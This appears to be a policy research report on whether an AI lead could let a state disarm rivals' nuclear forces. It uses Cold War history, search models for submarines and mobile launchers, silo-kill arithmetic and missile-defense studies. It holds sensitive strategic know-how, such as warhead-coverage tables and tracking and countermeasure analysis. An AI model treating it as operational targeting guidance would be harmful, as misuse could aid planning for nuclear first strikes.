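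The tracking did allow damage limitation. A Soviet leader who knew about it would have had to plan for losing much of the submarine force early in a war. But most of the tracking was secret, which probably helped it work for so long.

### The 1991 hunt for Iraqi launchers

Submarine tracking never had to end in an attack, so nobody knows how well one would have gone. The hunt for Iraq's mobile launchers during the Gulf War included actual attacks, and the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) examined the results in detail.

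Iraq was firing modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia from large trucks. The American-led coalition controlled the air almost from the start. Over 43 days it carried out about 1,460 strikes against Iraq's ballistic missile forces. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or structures where launchers might hide, such as highway overpasses, and about 30 percent hit factories and other infrastructure. Only about 215 were reported as attacks on mobile launchers. Another 1,000 or so patrol flights searched for launchers but bombed something else instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* includes such patrols in its higher count of 2,493 sorties.

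Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed at least nine more. The survey could not confirm any of the aircrews' claims. It estimated that Iraq had at most thirty-odd mobile launchers when the war began, so aircrews had claimed more than twice that number, and 19 are known to have survived. A few of the claims may have been correct, but most of the pilots had probably hit decoys, fuel trucks or other vehicles. Time reported afterward that Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams conceded the damage "was less than we previously thought."

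The survey gives several reasons for the failure:

- More than 80 percent of the launches took place at night, and crews could drive away from a launch site within minutes of firing.
- Patrolling aircraft saw 42 launches happen. In only eight cases could the crew find the target well enough to drop a weapon.
- Iraq used decoys so good that UN observers on the ground could not tell them from real launchers at more than 25 yards.
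- Iraqi units avoided radio before a launch. Analysts later concluded that they had received their orders by landline or courier.

The Air Force had reason to expect this difficulty. In late 1990 it flew several kinds of strike aircraft at night against a real Scud launcher, which proved "virtually impossible to find" even though the crews had its precise coordinates.

The hunt did have some effect. Iraq launched 33 missiles in the first week (4.7 a day) and 55 in the remaining 36 days (1.5 a day). The U.S. Air Force survey calls it plausible that harassment from the air caused part of this drop, though launches picked up again toward the end of the war. The drop was useful to the United States, which was trying to keep Israel out of the fighting, but the 55 later launches would have been a disaster if the missiles had been nuclear.

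Iraq adapted quickly and did not need technology equal to the coalition's to do so. Much of its mobile force had probably left its central bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the bombing started. Its crews also set up for launch much faster than they had in the war with Iran, which eliminated the long preparation that American planners had hoped to spot.

American intelligence did no better with Iraq's nuclear program. On the eve of the war, the planners' target list had one nuclear site besides a uranium mine. By the end of the war it had eight, and the Defense Intelligence Agency considered five of them destroyed. UN inspectors then found 21 sites. An attacker in this position would have believed it had succeeded, which is the danger Lalwani warned of.

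Still, the hunt is weak evidence of what a state with much better AI could do. Pilots in 1991 had to tell one truck from another on a grainy infrared display, and automated image analysis might do that far better. The coalition was also using conventional bombs, which need a precise target, whereas a nuclear warhead could destroy a launcher whose position was known only roughly. Search models that account for modern satellites are a better basis for judging how vulnerable mobile launchers are today. The hunt does show that control of the air and many aircraft are not enough to destroy mobile launchers, and that confident reports of success can be almost entirely wrong.

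### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a program to build a shield against Soviet missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, and critics called it Star Wars. Much of the research was on lasers and other weapons in orbit. The United States never built the shield, and Defense Secretary Les Aspin ended the program in 1993.

SDI therefore never gave the United States a usable lead. The case is still informative because the Soviet Union had to plan against the possibility that it would, and some of those plans are now public. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig 2017) reconstructs them from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry.

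The Soviet Union first planned to copy the Americans. In July 1985 the leadership approved two huge research programs, one on ground-based missile defense and the other on weapons in space. They were meant to provide the technology for a layered Soviet shield by 1995, in case the country needed one. Many of the projects were old. Design bureaus had been working on some since the 1970s and used SDI to justify asking for more money. The best known was Skif, an anti-satellite laser. The leadership cancelled most of the experiments planned for a Skif mock-up because it feared upsetting arms control talks. When the mock-up was launched in May 1987, a software error kept it from reaching orbit.

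The second plan was cheaper. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to reach agreement at their summit in Reykjavik, the Soviet leadership asked for ways to defeat an American shield. The defense ministry and industry presented two programs in July 1987. Some of the measures were simple:

- New engines would shorten the time a missile spends under power, when its hot exhaust makes it easiest to see and hit.
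- Missiles would rotate in flight and carry heat-absorbing material, so that a laser could not burn through one spot.
- Decoys and maneuvering warheads would confuse interceptors later in the flight.
- Anti-satellite weapons would attack the parts of the shield that were in orbit.

A more ambitious idea was a large "modular" missile with several second stages. It would split into as many as eight or ten powered pieces early in flight, so the shield would face many more targets almost at once. According to Podvig, most of the projects in the two programs used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive. He argues that these projects gave Soviet leaders the confidence to keep negotiating cuts in their own arsenal, and in 1987 the leaders effectively dropped their demand for limits on SDI.

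The Soviet Union never carried out the missile countermeasures. They were contingency plans, to be used if the two sides failed to agree on cuts or if the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited missile defenses. This makes SDI the closest historical parallel to exit from an AI treaty. The Soviets planned their response before any American withdrawal. Parties to an AI treaty could also prepare countermeasures while it was still in force, so that they could respond sooner if one party left.

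Even so, the Soviets took more than four years after Reagan's speech to approve a coherent response, and the countermeasures had to wait for the next generation of missiles, which was not due until about the mid-1990s. That was soon enough only because the shield was even further away. A Soviet commission of scientists and officials had concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

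Some people credit SDI with a larger effect. If they are right, the mere prospect of a shield can coerce a nuclear rival. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, believes that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. A stronger view is that the Soviet leaders saw that they could not afford to compete and gave in. Podvig finds little support for that in the documents. At Reykjavik the Soviets offered large cuts and then withdrew the offer because Reagan would not limit SDI, so the program delayed an agreement. It also failed to discourage the Soviets from investing in new missiles. Podvig's evidence is better than the recollections the debate used to rest on, though one official's archive cannot show everything that worried Gorbachev.

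### Did rivals adapt in time?

This history can be read as reassuring. The Soviet Union broke the monopoly, quieted its submarines and found cheap answers to SDI. Iraq preserved its launchers against an air force it could not fight. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, attributes the survival of deterrence to deterrence theory, luck and, above all, the slow pace of change. No single new weapon was important enough, or arrived quickly enough, to overturn deterrence before the other side could respond.

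The other reading is that the Soviet Union really was vulnerable to a first strike at times and was lucky that none came. It had no dependable second-strike force for more than a decade after 1945. Later, its submarines were much easier to find than outside experts realized, and for part of that time the United States was also developing missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. On this reading, deterrence held because American leaders were cautious and could not be sure a strike would succeed, and a more reckless government might have attacked.

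The second reading fits the facts better, although none of these windows is known to have offered anything close to a certain disarming strike. The Soviets took 20 years to adjust, so it is more accurate to say that they adapted before anyone tested them than that they adapted "in time".

There are also too few cases to support much confidence. Only two leads, the early nuclear advantage and submarine tracking, gave the United States a working advantage over the Soviet Union. If each had carried a 50 percent chance of an American first strike, there would still have been a one in four chance that neither led to one.

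These leads also lasted far longer than the 11 months in the earlier example of an American exit. Even with decades of superior technology, the United States did not gain a disarming capability over a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, which suggests that rivals' deterrents would survive an 11-month AI lead if it turned into weapons at the same pace. The history would be much weaker evidence if AI did most of the research, which did not happen in any of these cases. The Soviet estimate was that beam-weapon prototypes would not arrive before 2000, 17 years after Reagan's speech. If automated research had cut that time in half, the prototypes could have appeared in 1991, several years before the Soviet Union expected to field the missiles designed to defeat them.

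Pimpale argues that this would be the normal situation under a large AI lead, because the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent new ones. The essay on superintelligence reaches a similar conclusion about states with no AI industry of their own, such as Russia, but says China could probably keep up well enough to leave an attacker unsure. The Iraqi case suggests that some defenses need no research. A rival that knows it is in danger can disperse its trucks, build decoys and stop using the radio within weeks. Iraq had more than four months of warning, while the Soviet submarine crews whom the Americans were following often had none.

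## Search models: finding submarines and mobile launchers

To destroy a Soviet submarine or an Iraqi missile truck, an attacker first had to find it. Analysts study this problem with search models, which use a sensor's range and error rate, the size of the search area and the target's speed to estimate how much of an arsenal an attacker could locate at one time.

### What passes through seawater

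Salt water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar and most radio waves close to the surface. Light reaches deeper but scatters, and little of it returns from more than about 200 meters down. Sound can carry for hundreds of miles in some layers of the deep ocean, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening.

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propellers without revealing the listener. But modern submarines are extremely quiet. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. He also reports a Chinese study of foreign listening equipment in the 250 km wide Miyako Strait, a main route from China's coastal seas to the Pacific. According to the study, a large seabed array would detect a slow submarine at somewhere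 between 5 and 63 km, and an array towed by a ship at 1 to 6 km.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, so it has time to leave.

The table summarizes the main methods, using figures from Stefanick and Pimpale.

| Method | What it detects | Reach | Main weakness |
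|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Machinery and propeller noise | 1–63 km for a slow submarine in the Miyako study | Quiet submarines and noisy seas |
| Active sonar | Echo of a sound pulse | 3.5–5 km in one Yellow Sea study; perhaps 50–100 km at low frequencies | Reveals the hunter |
| Magnetic sensors | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km; 6 km claimed for new sensors | Signal falls with the cube of distance |
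| Satellite radar | Traces of a wake on the sea surface | Global, day and night | Weak against slow, deep submarines |
| Lidar | Laser light reflected from the hull | About the top 200 meters of water | Cloud and sea ice |
| Underwater drones | Whatever their sonar or magnetic sensors detect | Short, but the drone can move closer | Limited speed, endurance and communications |

The cube in the magnetic row severely limits detection range, because a sensor that works at 1 km has to become 216 times more sensitive to work at 6 km. Stefanick adds that a sensor this sensitive would be very easy to fool with a decoy that imitated a submarine's magnetism.

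Satellite radar cannot penetrate seawater, but a submarine's wake can reach the surface some distance behind it and change the pattern of small waves. American and Soviet scientists worked extensively on detecting this change from orbit. The effect is strongest when a submarine is fast and shallow, but missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect one in those conditions without many false alarms.

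Lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections, does not need the submarine to move, but each beam searches only a thin line of ocean. Stefanick calculates that a satellite traveling at 7 km a second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to land three on a hull ten meters across. Even if the lines could be 100 meters apart, one beam would search about 0.7 square km a second, and searching ten million square km in an hour would take about 4,000 beams overhead at once.

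Clouds also hinder the search, covering between half and nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. Waiting works much better against a small force. If each patrol area is clear 30 percent of the time, a single submarine is exposed on three days in ten. Five submarines in areas with unrelated weather would all be exposed at once on about one day in 400.

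Pimpale also suggests neutrino detectors, because a submarine's reactor may emit 10^18 neutrinos a second and no shielding can block them. He calls the idea speculative. The neutrinos spread out as they travel, so a detector 10 km away would receive a millionth as many as one 10 meters away.

### A thousand false contacts

All these sensors sometimes report a submarine where there is none. If ten million square km of ocean is divided into 100,000 cells, each 10 km on a side, a sensor that gives a false alarm in 1 percent of empty cells will report about 1,000 false contacts in every scan. If the area contains five submarines and the sensor has a 90 percent chance of detecting each one, it will also detect four or five of them on average. Any one contact then has less than a 0.5 percent chance of being a submarine.

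The searcher can scan again to remove false contacts, but this helps little unless the second scan comes quickly, because submarines move. If they stayed still and random noise caused all the false alarms, only about ten of the 1,000 false contacts would appear again in a second scan, and a third would probably remove those. But a submarine moving at 9 km an hour could be in any of nine cells an hour later, so the searcher has to accept a second contact in any of the nine. About 86 false contacts would pass that test by chance. After six hours the submarine could be in any of roughly 100 cells, and about 630 would pass. Repeated scans also fail to remove false contacts that have a lasting cause, such as a decoy.

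The searcher could instead make the sensor less sensitive. In a standard statistical model with bell-curve noise, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent reduces false contacts from 1,000 to 10, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real submarine from 90 percent to about 46 percent.

AI could ease this tradeoff by combining weak signals, such as a faint sound and a slight ripple, that might reveal a submarine only when taken together. In the same model, using four equally good sensors with independent errors on the same cell doubles the signal's strength relative to the noise. With the false-alarm rate still at 0.01 percent, the chance of detection rises from 46 percent to more than 99.9 percent.

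This is the best technical reason to think that AI could make submarines easier to find. But all four sensors have to cover the same cell at about the same time, and a magnetic sensor with a range of 1 km will rarely be in the right place in the open ocean. The most sensitive methods also require pooling the raw data before checking whether anything is there, and Stefanick notes that this means moving large amounts of data over links that an enemy can disrupt. The sensors' errors may not be independent, because the same storm can degrade several sensors at once.

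In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that the only real improvement in detection came from using AI to process passive sonar. That improvement was incremental, and Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades "highly unlikely." Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering, is more worried and suggests that AI, drone ships and new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide.

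### Submarines over the next 20 years

Stefanick judges that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond. His argument rests partly on the difficulty of searching for a moving target. A hunter that sweeps an area in parallel strips will find a stationary target within a known time, T. A moving target can enter water the hunter has already searched, so the chance of having found it by time t is about 1 − e^(−t/T). That chance is 63 percent after T, 95 percent after 3T and 99 percent after 4.6T, and it never reaches 100 percent. False alarms lengthen the search because the hunter has to investigate them.

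Searching for submarines also puts the hunter at risk. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, which are waters near home that their ships, aircraft and seabed sensors protect. American attack submarines would have to search these waters while the defenders searched for them. If a hunter needs 30 days on average to find its target and the defenders need ten to find the hunter, the defenders have a 75 percent chance of succeeding first. Five hunters, each after a different submarine, would all find their targets before being found about once in 1,000 attempts. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its follower past friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing."

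The United States has fewer attack submarines for hunting other submarines than it once did. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in its whole fleet in 2022, and it would want many of those for other tasks in a war.

Underwater drones could provide enough vessels to follow missile submarines, but Stefanick doubts that they could do so secretly within the next decade or two. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so a single drone would have to maneuver faster than its target for long periods to work out the distance. Several drones could compare directions, but their messages might reveal them. Near a bastion, the defender's drones have the advantage because they can recharge close by and do not need to hide. They can also act as decoys. A Russian design bureau advertises a drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 km, but it is not known whether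 it works.

Pimpale agrees that no single technology will expose submarines, but argues that a combination could. Radar and lidar satellites would sweep the oceans for submarines, and drones would follow the ones they found. He argues that most of the missing pieces are software, such as signal processing and drone autonomy, where AI could bring fast progress. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead could field such a system in two to four years.

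Stefanick and Pimpale disagree mainly about who will have the better technology. Stefanick expects the United States and its allies to improve their sensors at roughly the same pace as China and Russia. Pimpale assumes that one side pulls far ahead, as might happen after a state left an AI treaty. His objection is fair, because a forecast that assumes parallel progress does not automatically apply when one side has a large AI lead.

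Much of Stefanick's argument would still hold. Better AI cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone, and a hunter in a bastion would still be far from home and close to the defender's aircraft. Pimpale accepts that several methods have hard physical limits. His system also needs satellites and drone fleets that a rival might notice, and it takes longer to field than the 11-month lead in the earlier example of an American exit. Stefanick's conclusion looks sound for a lead of that length, but it would be much less secure if the lead lasted several years.

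Pimpale also suggests that an attacker might not need to find every submarine if missile defenses could stop the missiles launched by those it missed. Even one missed American submarine would leave the attacker facing 80 to 100 warheads, so it would need far better defenses than any country has now.

Cote (2019) argues that how well a submarine can hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square km of ocean, so a Chinese attacker would have to search almost everywhere. An American attacker would know roughly where to find China's submarines but would have to search in defended waters. These waters are difficult for sonar, since background noise in parts of the South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. But China's submarines may be the noisiest of the three fleets, though Stefanick expects them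 to improve.

### Tracking mobile launchers

A missile truck is a large object in the open air, so a satellite can see it far more easily than it can see a submarine. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, published in 2020 by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, argues that the United States and other states are becoming better able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

The attacker has to know where the truck will be when the warhead arrives. If the truck can travel in any direction at speeds up to v, after time t it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)², which grows with the square of the time since the attacker last saw it. Cutting that time from 60 minutes to five makes the area 144 times smaller. The table assumes a speed of 40 km an hour and, purely for illustration, that one warhead can disable a truck anywhere within 50 square km.

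| Time since last seen | Distance the truck could have gone | Area it could be in | Warheads needed to cover the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 7 |
| 35 minutes | 23 km | 1,710 sq km | 35 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 sq km | 101 |
| 90 minutes | 60 km | 11,310 sq km | 227 |

China has 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. On these assumptions, the United States could cover all of them with its 1,770 deployed warheads only if the delay for each launcher was less than about 22 minutes, and it would have no warheads left for other targets.

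The delay includes the missile's flight, which takes about half an hour between continents. If satellites passed every five minutes instead of every 60, the longest delay would fall from 90 minutes to 35, and the search area would shrink by a factor of less than seven, rather than the 144 it would be without the flight time. An attacker could do better by firing from nearby or by sending new coordinates to a weapon in flight. The search is also much easier if a truck can only move along a single mountain road, because the stretch it might be on grows in proportion to time, while the area of a circle grows with the square of time.

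*Hide and Seek* (2021), Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most direct test of whether satellites could keep up with mobile launchers. MacDonald linked several models. He designed groups of radar satellites and ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a scenario many times with random variations, to see how well the satellites detected launchers. He then modeled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position and simulated covering the area where it might be with warheads, much as in the table. He tested attacks on a peer and on a weaker country, using real nuclear forces as a guide.

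Tracking required at least 50 satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that the system was vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that the defender already had. He concluded that current or future radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile launchers much.

AI is more likely to change the cost than any other part of this result. Pimpale says that the United States is already developing a satellite network to track moving vehicles, with the first launches planned for 2028, and that a network able to follow trucks across a whole country needs no AI advantage. The countermeasures support MacDonald's conclusion better than the cost does, because they do not depend on satellites being expensive.

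In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined whether a proposed US radar satellite system could track the DF-31, a truck-mounted Chinese missile. He doubted that the satellites could follow the trucks continuously if China took countermeasures. But he also found that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was large enough to make up for imprecise tracking.

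Wu Riqiang's *Living with Uncertainty* (*International Security*, 2020) models an American first strike on China's nuclear forces and finds that Chinese retaliation was not assured. China relied instead on the United States being unsure that a strike would destroy all of those forces. That protection is weaker than what Stefanick claims for submarines, and a better tracking system would reduce it. China's position has since changed because it now has several hundred silos that an attacker would also have to destroy.

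### Hiding a truck from a satellite

The cheapest countermeasure is to cover the roads. Metal netting with small enough holes blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Cameras can see through the netting on a clear day, but the defender can add opaque fabric. Pimpale thinks a state could cover a few hundred miles of remote government road within months.

Pimpale describes further moves on both sides. The attacker could use lasers in orbit to look for exhaust gas leaking from the netting. The defender could then seal and ventilate the tunnels or switch to electric trucks. Either would cost much more, and the defender might end up with a network of fixed shelters instead of a cheap force that could go anywhere. The United States considered schemes like this for its MX missile and abandoned them. Pimpale sees forcing the defender into such a network as a partial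 victory for the attacker, but the missiles would still be hard to destroy, since the attacker would not know which part of the tunnels to hit.

Decoys are especially effective because they multiply the number of targets. Under the table's assumptions, covering 132 launchers with a 15-minute delay takes 924 warheads. If each launcher has three convincing decoys, the total rises to 3,696, about twice as many as the United States has deployed. But a decoy has to behave like a real launcher, and driving hundreds of them around takes people and money.

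A defender can also jam the radar. The simplest way is to mask the returning signal with noise, but a strong jammer reveals its own location. The defender can instead send back false reflections that look like extra trucks. This takes less power, but Stefanick notes that the jammer needs very good information about where the satellite is.

Finally, the defender can attack the satellites. If it blinded them for an hour, each truck could be anywhere in about 5,000 square km by the end, and the attacker would have to find all the trucks again. A large constellation would be harder to blind than a handful of satellites. Attacking satellites in a crisis could also start the war that the defender feared.

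Launchers are therefore easier to find than submarines, but also easier to protect if their owner knows about the threat. For this reason, Pimpale expects an attacker to develop its tracking in secret, perhaps by adding radar to a commercial communications network. If it succeeded, the rival's launchers would be vulnerable until the rival found out and finished deploying its netting.

### Accuracy and silos

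The locations of silos are known, so destroying one depends on whether a warhead can land close enough. Analysts commonly estimate the chance of destroying a silo as 1 − 0.5^(R²/C²), where R is the maximum distance at which the explosion would destroy it and C is the distance of the target within which half of all warheads land. The chance is 50 percent when C equals R and about 94 percent when C is half of R.

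Better accuracy helps much more than a bigger bomb. The distance at which a bomb can destroy its target grows only with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the miss distance has the same effect as making the bomb eight times more powerful.

Lieber and Press based much of their case on this improvement. In 2006 they modeled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying Russia's whole long-range arsenal. In a 2017 article they argued that greater accuracy and better sensors were making nuclear forces in general more vulnerable. Building on their work, Pimpale argues that if missiles miss by only a few meters, an attacker could use much smaller warheads. He estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he thinks would make leaders more willing to consider one. His argument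 is speculative, but if he is right, one of the restraints that Winter-Levy sees in the early Cold War would be weaker.

The argument that accurate warheads threaten silos is strong. China has 343 silos. If an attacker aimed one warhead at each, with a 94 percent chance of destroying it, about 21 silos would survive on average. With two warheads per silo, and if their failures were independent, one or two would survive.

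The assumptions about the rest of the attack are weaker. The 2006 model depended on catching Russia by surprise, with most of its submarines in port and its silo missiles still on the ground when the warheads arrived. Russia could defeat even perfectly accurate missiles by launching its own on warning of an attack. Pimpale, who is sympathetic to Lieber and Press, says that the 2006 paper makes several optimistic assumptions and that the 2017 paper does not analyze the new submarine-hunting technologies in depth.

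An unsigned research proposal that the Stanton Foundation published in 2021 as a model for grant applicants argues that analysts in this debate have overestimated sensors because they ignored how radar satellites operate. For example, one radar mode detects only moving targets, so it loses a truck that stops. Another has a narrow field of view, so it may be pointing elsewhere. This is a thin source, but it identifies a real gap between showing that a satellite can see a truck and showing that it can follow 132 of them.

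### How alert levels change the search

The same arsenal can become much harder to find within a few weeks if its launchers and submarines leave their bases. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, whose locations an attacker can know in advance, and most of their submarines in port. On a quiet day, an attacker might have to search for only one Chinese submarine at sea, because the rest of China's arsenal would be at fixed locations.

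Suppose the attacker has a 95 percent chance of locating any one hidden submarine or launcher. If China sends five submarines to sea and disperses all 132 intercontinental launchers, the attacker has 137 targets to find. It would miss about seven on average, and if the chances were independent, its chance of finding them all would be less than one in 1,000. China would also have moved warheads out of storage by then, so each missed target would be more dangerous.

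Pimpale considers an attack "out of the blue" the most feasible kind because it avoids most of the search. But the attacker would have to prepare for months without the rival noticing, and any leak could prompt the rival to disperse its forces. A surprise attack is also hard to reconcile with an open exit from an AI treaty, which would warn rivals to send out their submarines and mobile launchers.

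Dispersal helps less if the attacker is already watching. An attack submarine waiting outside a port can follow its target as it leaves, without a random search. A satellite network with no gaps in its coverage could follow each truck from the garrison gate. A rival would do best to disperse its launchers before such a network was complete, or to move them through tunnels and mix them with decoys on the way out.

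A state also cannot keep all its forces on alert forever, because submarines need maintenance and crews need rest. A state that left a treaty could wait for its rivals to lower their alert levels, although a long wait would use up its AI lead.

### What published models leave out

Analysts outside government have to guess the numbers that matter most, including how far away American sonar can hear a Chinese submarine and how many satellites the new American tracking network will have. The Miyako figures are Chinese estimates of other countries' equipment. Public testimony gives only hints. Stefanick quotes a retired American naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them in a crisis.

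The larger omission is intelligence from other sources. Most search models assume the target could be anywhere, but the Americans who tracked Soviet submarines also intercepted signals and, according to Pimpale, tapped undersea cables. In the earlier example, a clue that narrowed the search from 100,000 cells to 1,000 would cut the false contacts from 1,000 to ten with the same sensor. AI might produce more such clues by translating intercepted messages or breaking into the computers that hold maintenance schedules. No public model can estimate how often that would work.

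Defenders also have secrets, including their patrol routes and decoys, so unclassified models are better at showing what an attacker would need than what any government can do. MacDonald's work shows that a state with fewer than about 50 suitable satellites probably cannot track launchers by radar alone, but it cannot rule out that a spy in a garrison would do the job more cheaply. Long and Green's history is a reason for caution about such models, because it shows that outside experts underestimated how well the United States could track Soviet submarines.

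### Deception and the limits of computation

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that states can also use AI to deceive, which predictions of a world without hiding places leave out. A state could use AI to design better decoys, coordinate their movements and feed false data to an enemy's sensors. Geist also argues that some of an attacker's tracking problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that even very powerful computers could not solve them in time to be useful.

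The claim about computing has some basis in mathematics. To track a submarine, a program must match the contacts in one scan with those in the next. A computer can do this efficiently for two scans, even with thousands of contacts. With three or more scans, the general problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly. The number of combinations grows very quickly as false contacts accumulate.

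Intractability offers less protection than it seems to, because the term describes the hardest cases and an attacker can often manage with a good answer instead of the best one. Tracking programs already settle for good answers, and they work well when false contacts are rare and scans are frequent. Better AI might find better shortcuts, so a state would be unwise to rely on intractability alone for its survival.

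A limit on information is more dependable. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power if false alarms are dense enough. If a decoy and a submarine produce the same signal at the sensor, no amount of computing can tell them apart from that signal. Seawater helps the defender because, in shallow water, the high-pitched details that would distinguish a recording from a real submarine fade with distance. A hunter has to come closer to tell them apart, which increases its own risk of detection.

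Geist's argument is therefore strongest for submarines near home and for launchers that can hide under cover. It is weaker where the attacker can get close or observe the same target with several kinds of sensors. An inflatable truck might fool a radar but not a heat sensor. A state with a large AI lead would also be better at spotting fakes, and its rival would have to design decoys without knowing what the leader's AI could recognize. The rival would still have the easier task, because only a few of its weapons need to survive, while the attacker has to identify nearly all of them.

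However, decoys can protect weapons without deterring an attack. They deter only if the leader doubts that it can tell them from real weapons. A leader that wrongly trusted its AI to tell them apart might strike, and the state it attacked would then use its surviving weapons in a war they were supposed to prevent.

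## Engineering and cost studies of missile defense

An attacker that failed to destroy a submarine or a few missile trucks would have to intercept the missiles they launched. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), by a panel of physicists and engineers, estimates that the United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defense since 1957, and concludes that none of the resulting systems has proven effective against intercontinental missiles.

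The panel asked whether the United States could, within the next 15 years, stop one North Korean missile or ten launched in quick succession. This is an easier problem than defending against Russia or China, which the panel left out because their missiles are more numerous and harder to stop.

### Three chances to stop a missile

A long-range missile flies in three phases. In *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026), Frederick Lamb, the panel's chairman, points out that the defense has a different target once the warhead separates from the missile.

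| Phase | Duration | Target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3–5 minutes | The whole missile, with its engines burning | Reaching it in time |
| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | The warhead, coasting through space | Telling it from decoys and debris |
| Terminal | Under a minute | The warhead, re-entering the atmosphere | Each site protects only a small area |

A missile is easiest to see during the boost phase because its exhaust is bright, and hitting it then stops all its warheads. But an interceptor on land, at sea or on an aircraft usually has to launch from within about 500 km of the intercept point, less than a minute after sensors confirm the missile's launch. An interceptor stationed off the coast of North Korea might manage this. Only interceptors in orbit could reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

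The existing American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, operates in the midcourse phase because that phase allows the most time. Satellites detect the launch within a minute, and radars then track the objects the missile releases. An interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a homing device about 1.4 meters long, into space. The kill vehicle picks out the warhead and destroys it by colliding with it.

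In the terminal phase, air resistance strips away light decoys, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. An interceptor launched after that must be based close to the warhead's target, so it can protect a city or a base but not a country.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that Israel's success against rockets is a poor guide to defense against intercontinental missiles. The rockets that Israel's Iron Dome was built to stop travel at about 1 km a second, while an intercontinental warhead travels at more than 7. Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 was a harder test. The defenders had advance warning and stopped 60 to 80 percent of the roughly 60 ballistic missiles that stayed on course. That was a success against conventional explosives, but the missiles that got through would have caused a catastrophe if they had been nuclear.

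### Telling warheads from decoys

In space there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can make balloons that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. Fragments of the rocket add to the objects that the defense must tell apart from the warhead. The US National Academies concluded in 2012 that no practical defense could avoid this problem, and called it the most formidable one in midcourse defense.

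The physicist Laura Grego co-chaired the American Physical Society panel, which draws on her 2016 analysis of the American system. That analysis found that the kill vehicle's own sensor can do little to help tell the objects apart. They appear to the sensor as points of light about a minute before impact, and it cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. The present kill vehicles can also receive little information from the ground after leaving their rockets.

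As of 2021, no missile defense flight test had included realistic countermeasures. When testers used decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to tell them apart by that difference. According to a 1999 American intelligence assessment, Russia and China had already been working on countermeasures for decades.

### What 44 interceptors could stop

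Pimpale describes the present system as 44 interceptors that each have a 55 percent chance of success. Both figures match the panel's. Alaska has 40 interceptors and California has four, and interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024.

If the defense fires four interceptors at each warhead and their failures are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.45^4, or about 4 percent, so the defense stops the warhead about 96 percent of the time. Pimpale traces President Trump's 2017 claim of 97 percent to this kind of arithmetic. At four shots each, 44 interceptors can cover 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959^11, or about 63 percent.

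The table applies the same assumptions to what a force might launch after a first strike has destroyed 90 percent of its warheads. The warhead counts before the strike are from Kristensen and Korda.

| Surviving force | Warheads launched | Shots at each | Average number that land |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, if attacked with only its peacetime deployment ready | 3 | 14 or 15 | Almost none |
| China, with its whole stockpile ready | 62 | One each for 44; none for 18 | 38 |
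| Russia's deployed warheads | 180 | One each for 44; none for 136 | 156 |

The system would have almost no chance of stopping Russia's surviving force, and it would not protect the United States from a Chinese force on alert. It looks surprisingly effective against a Chinese force that is not on alert, which is another reason it matters whether China keeps its warheads in storage.

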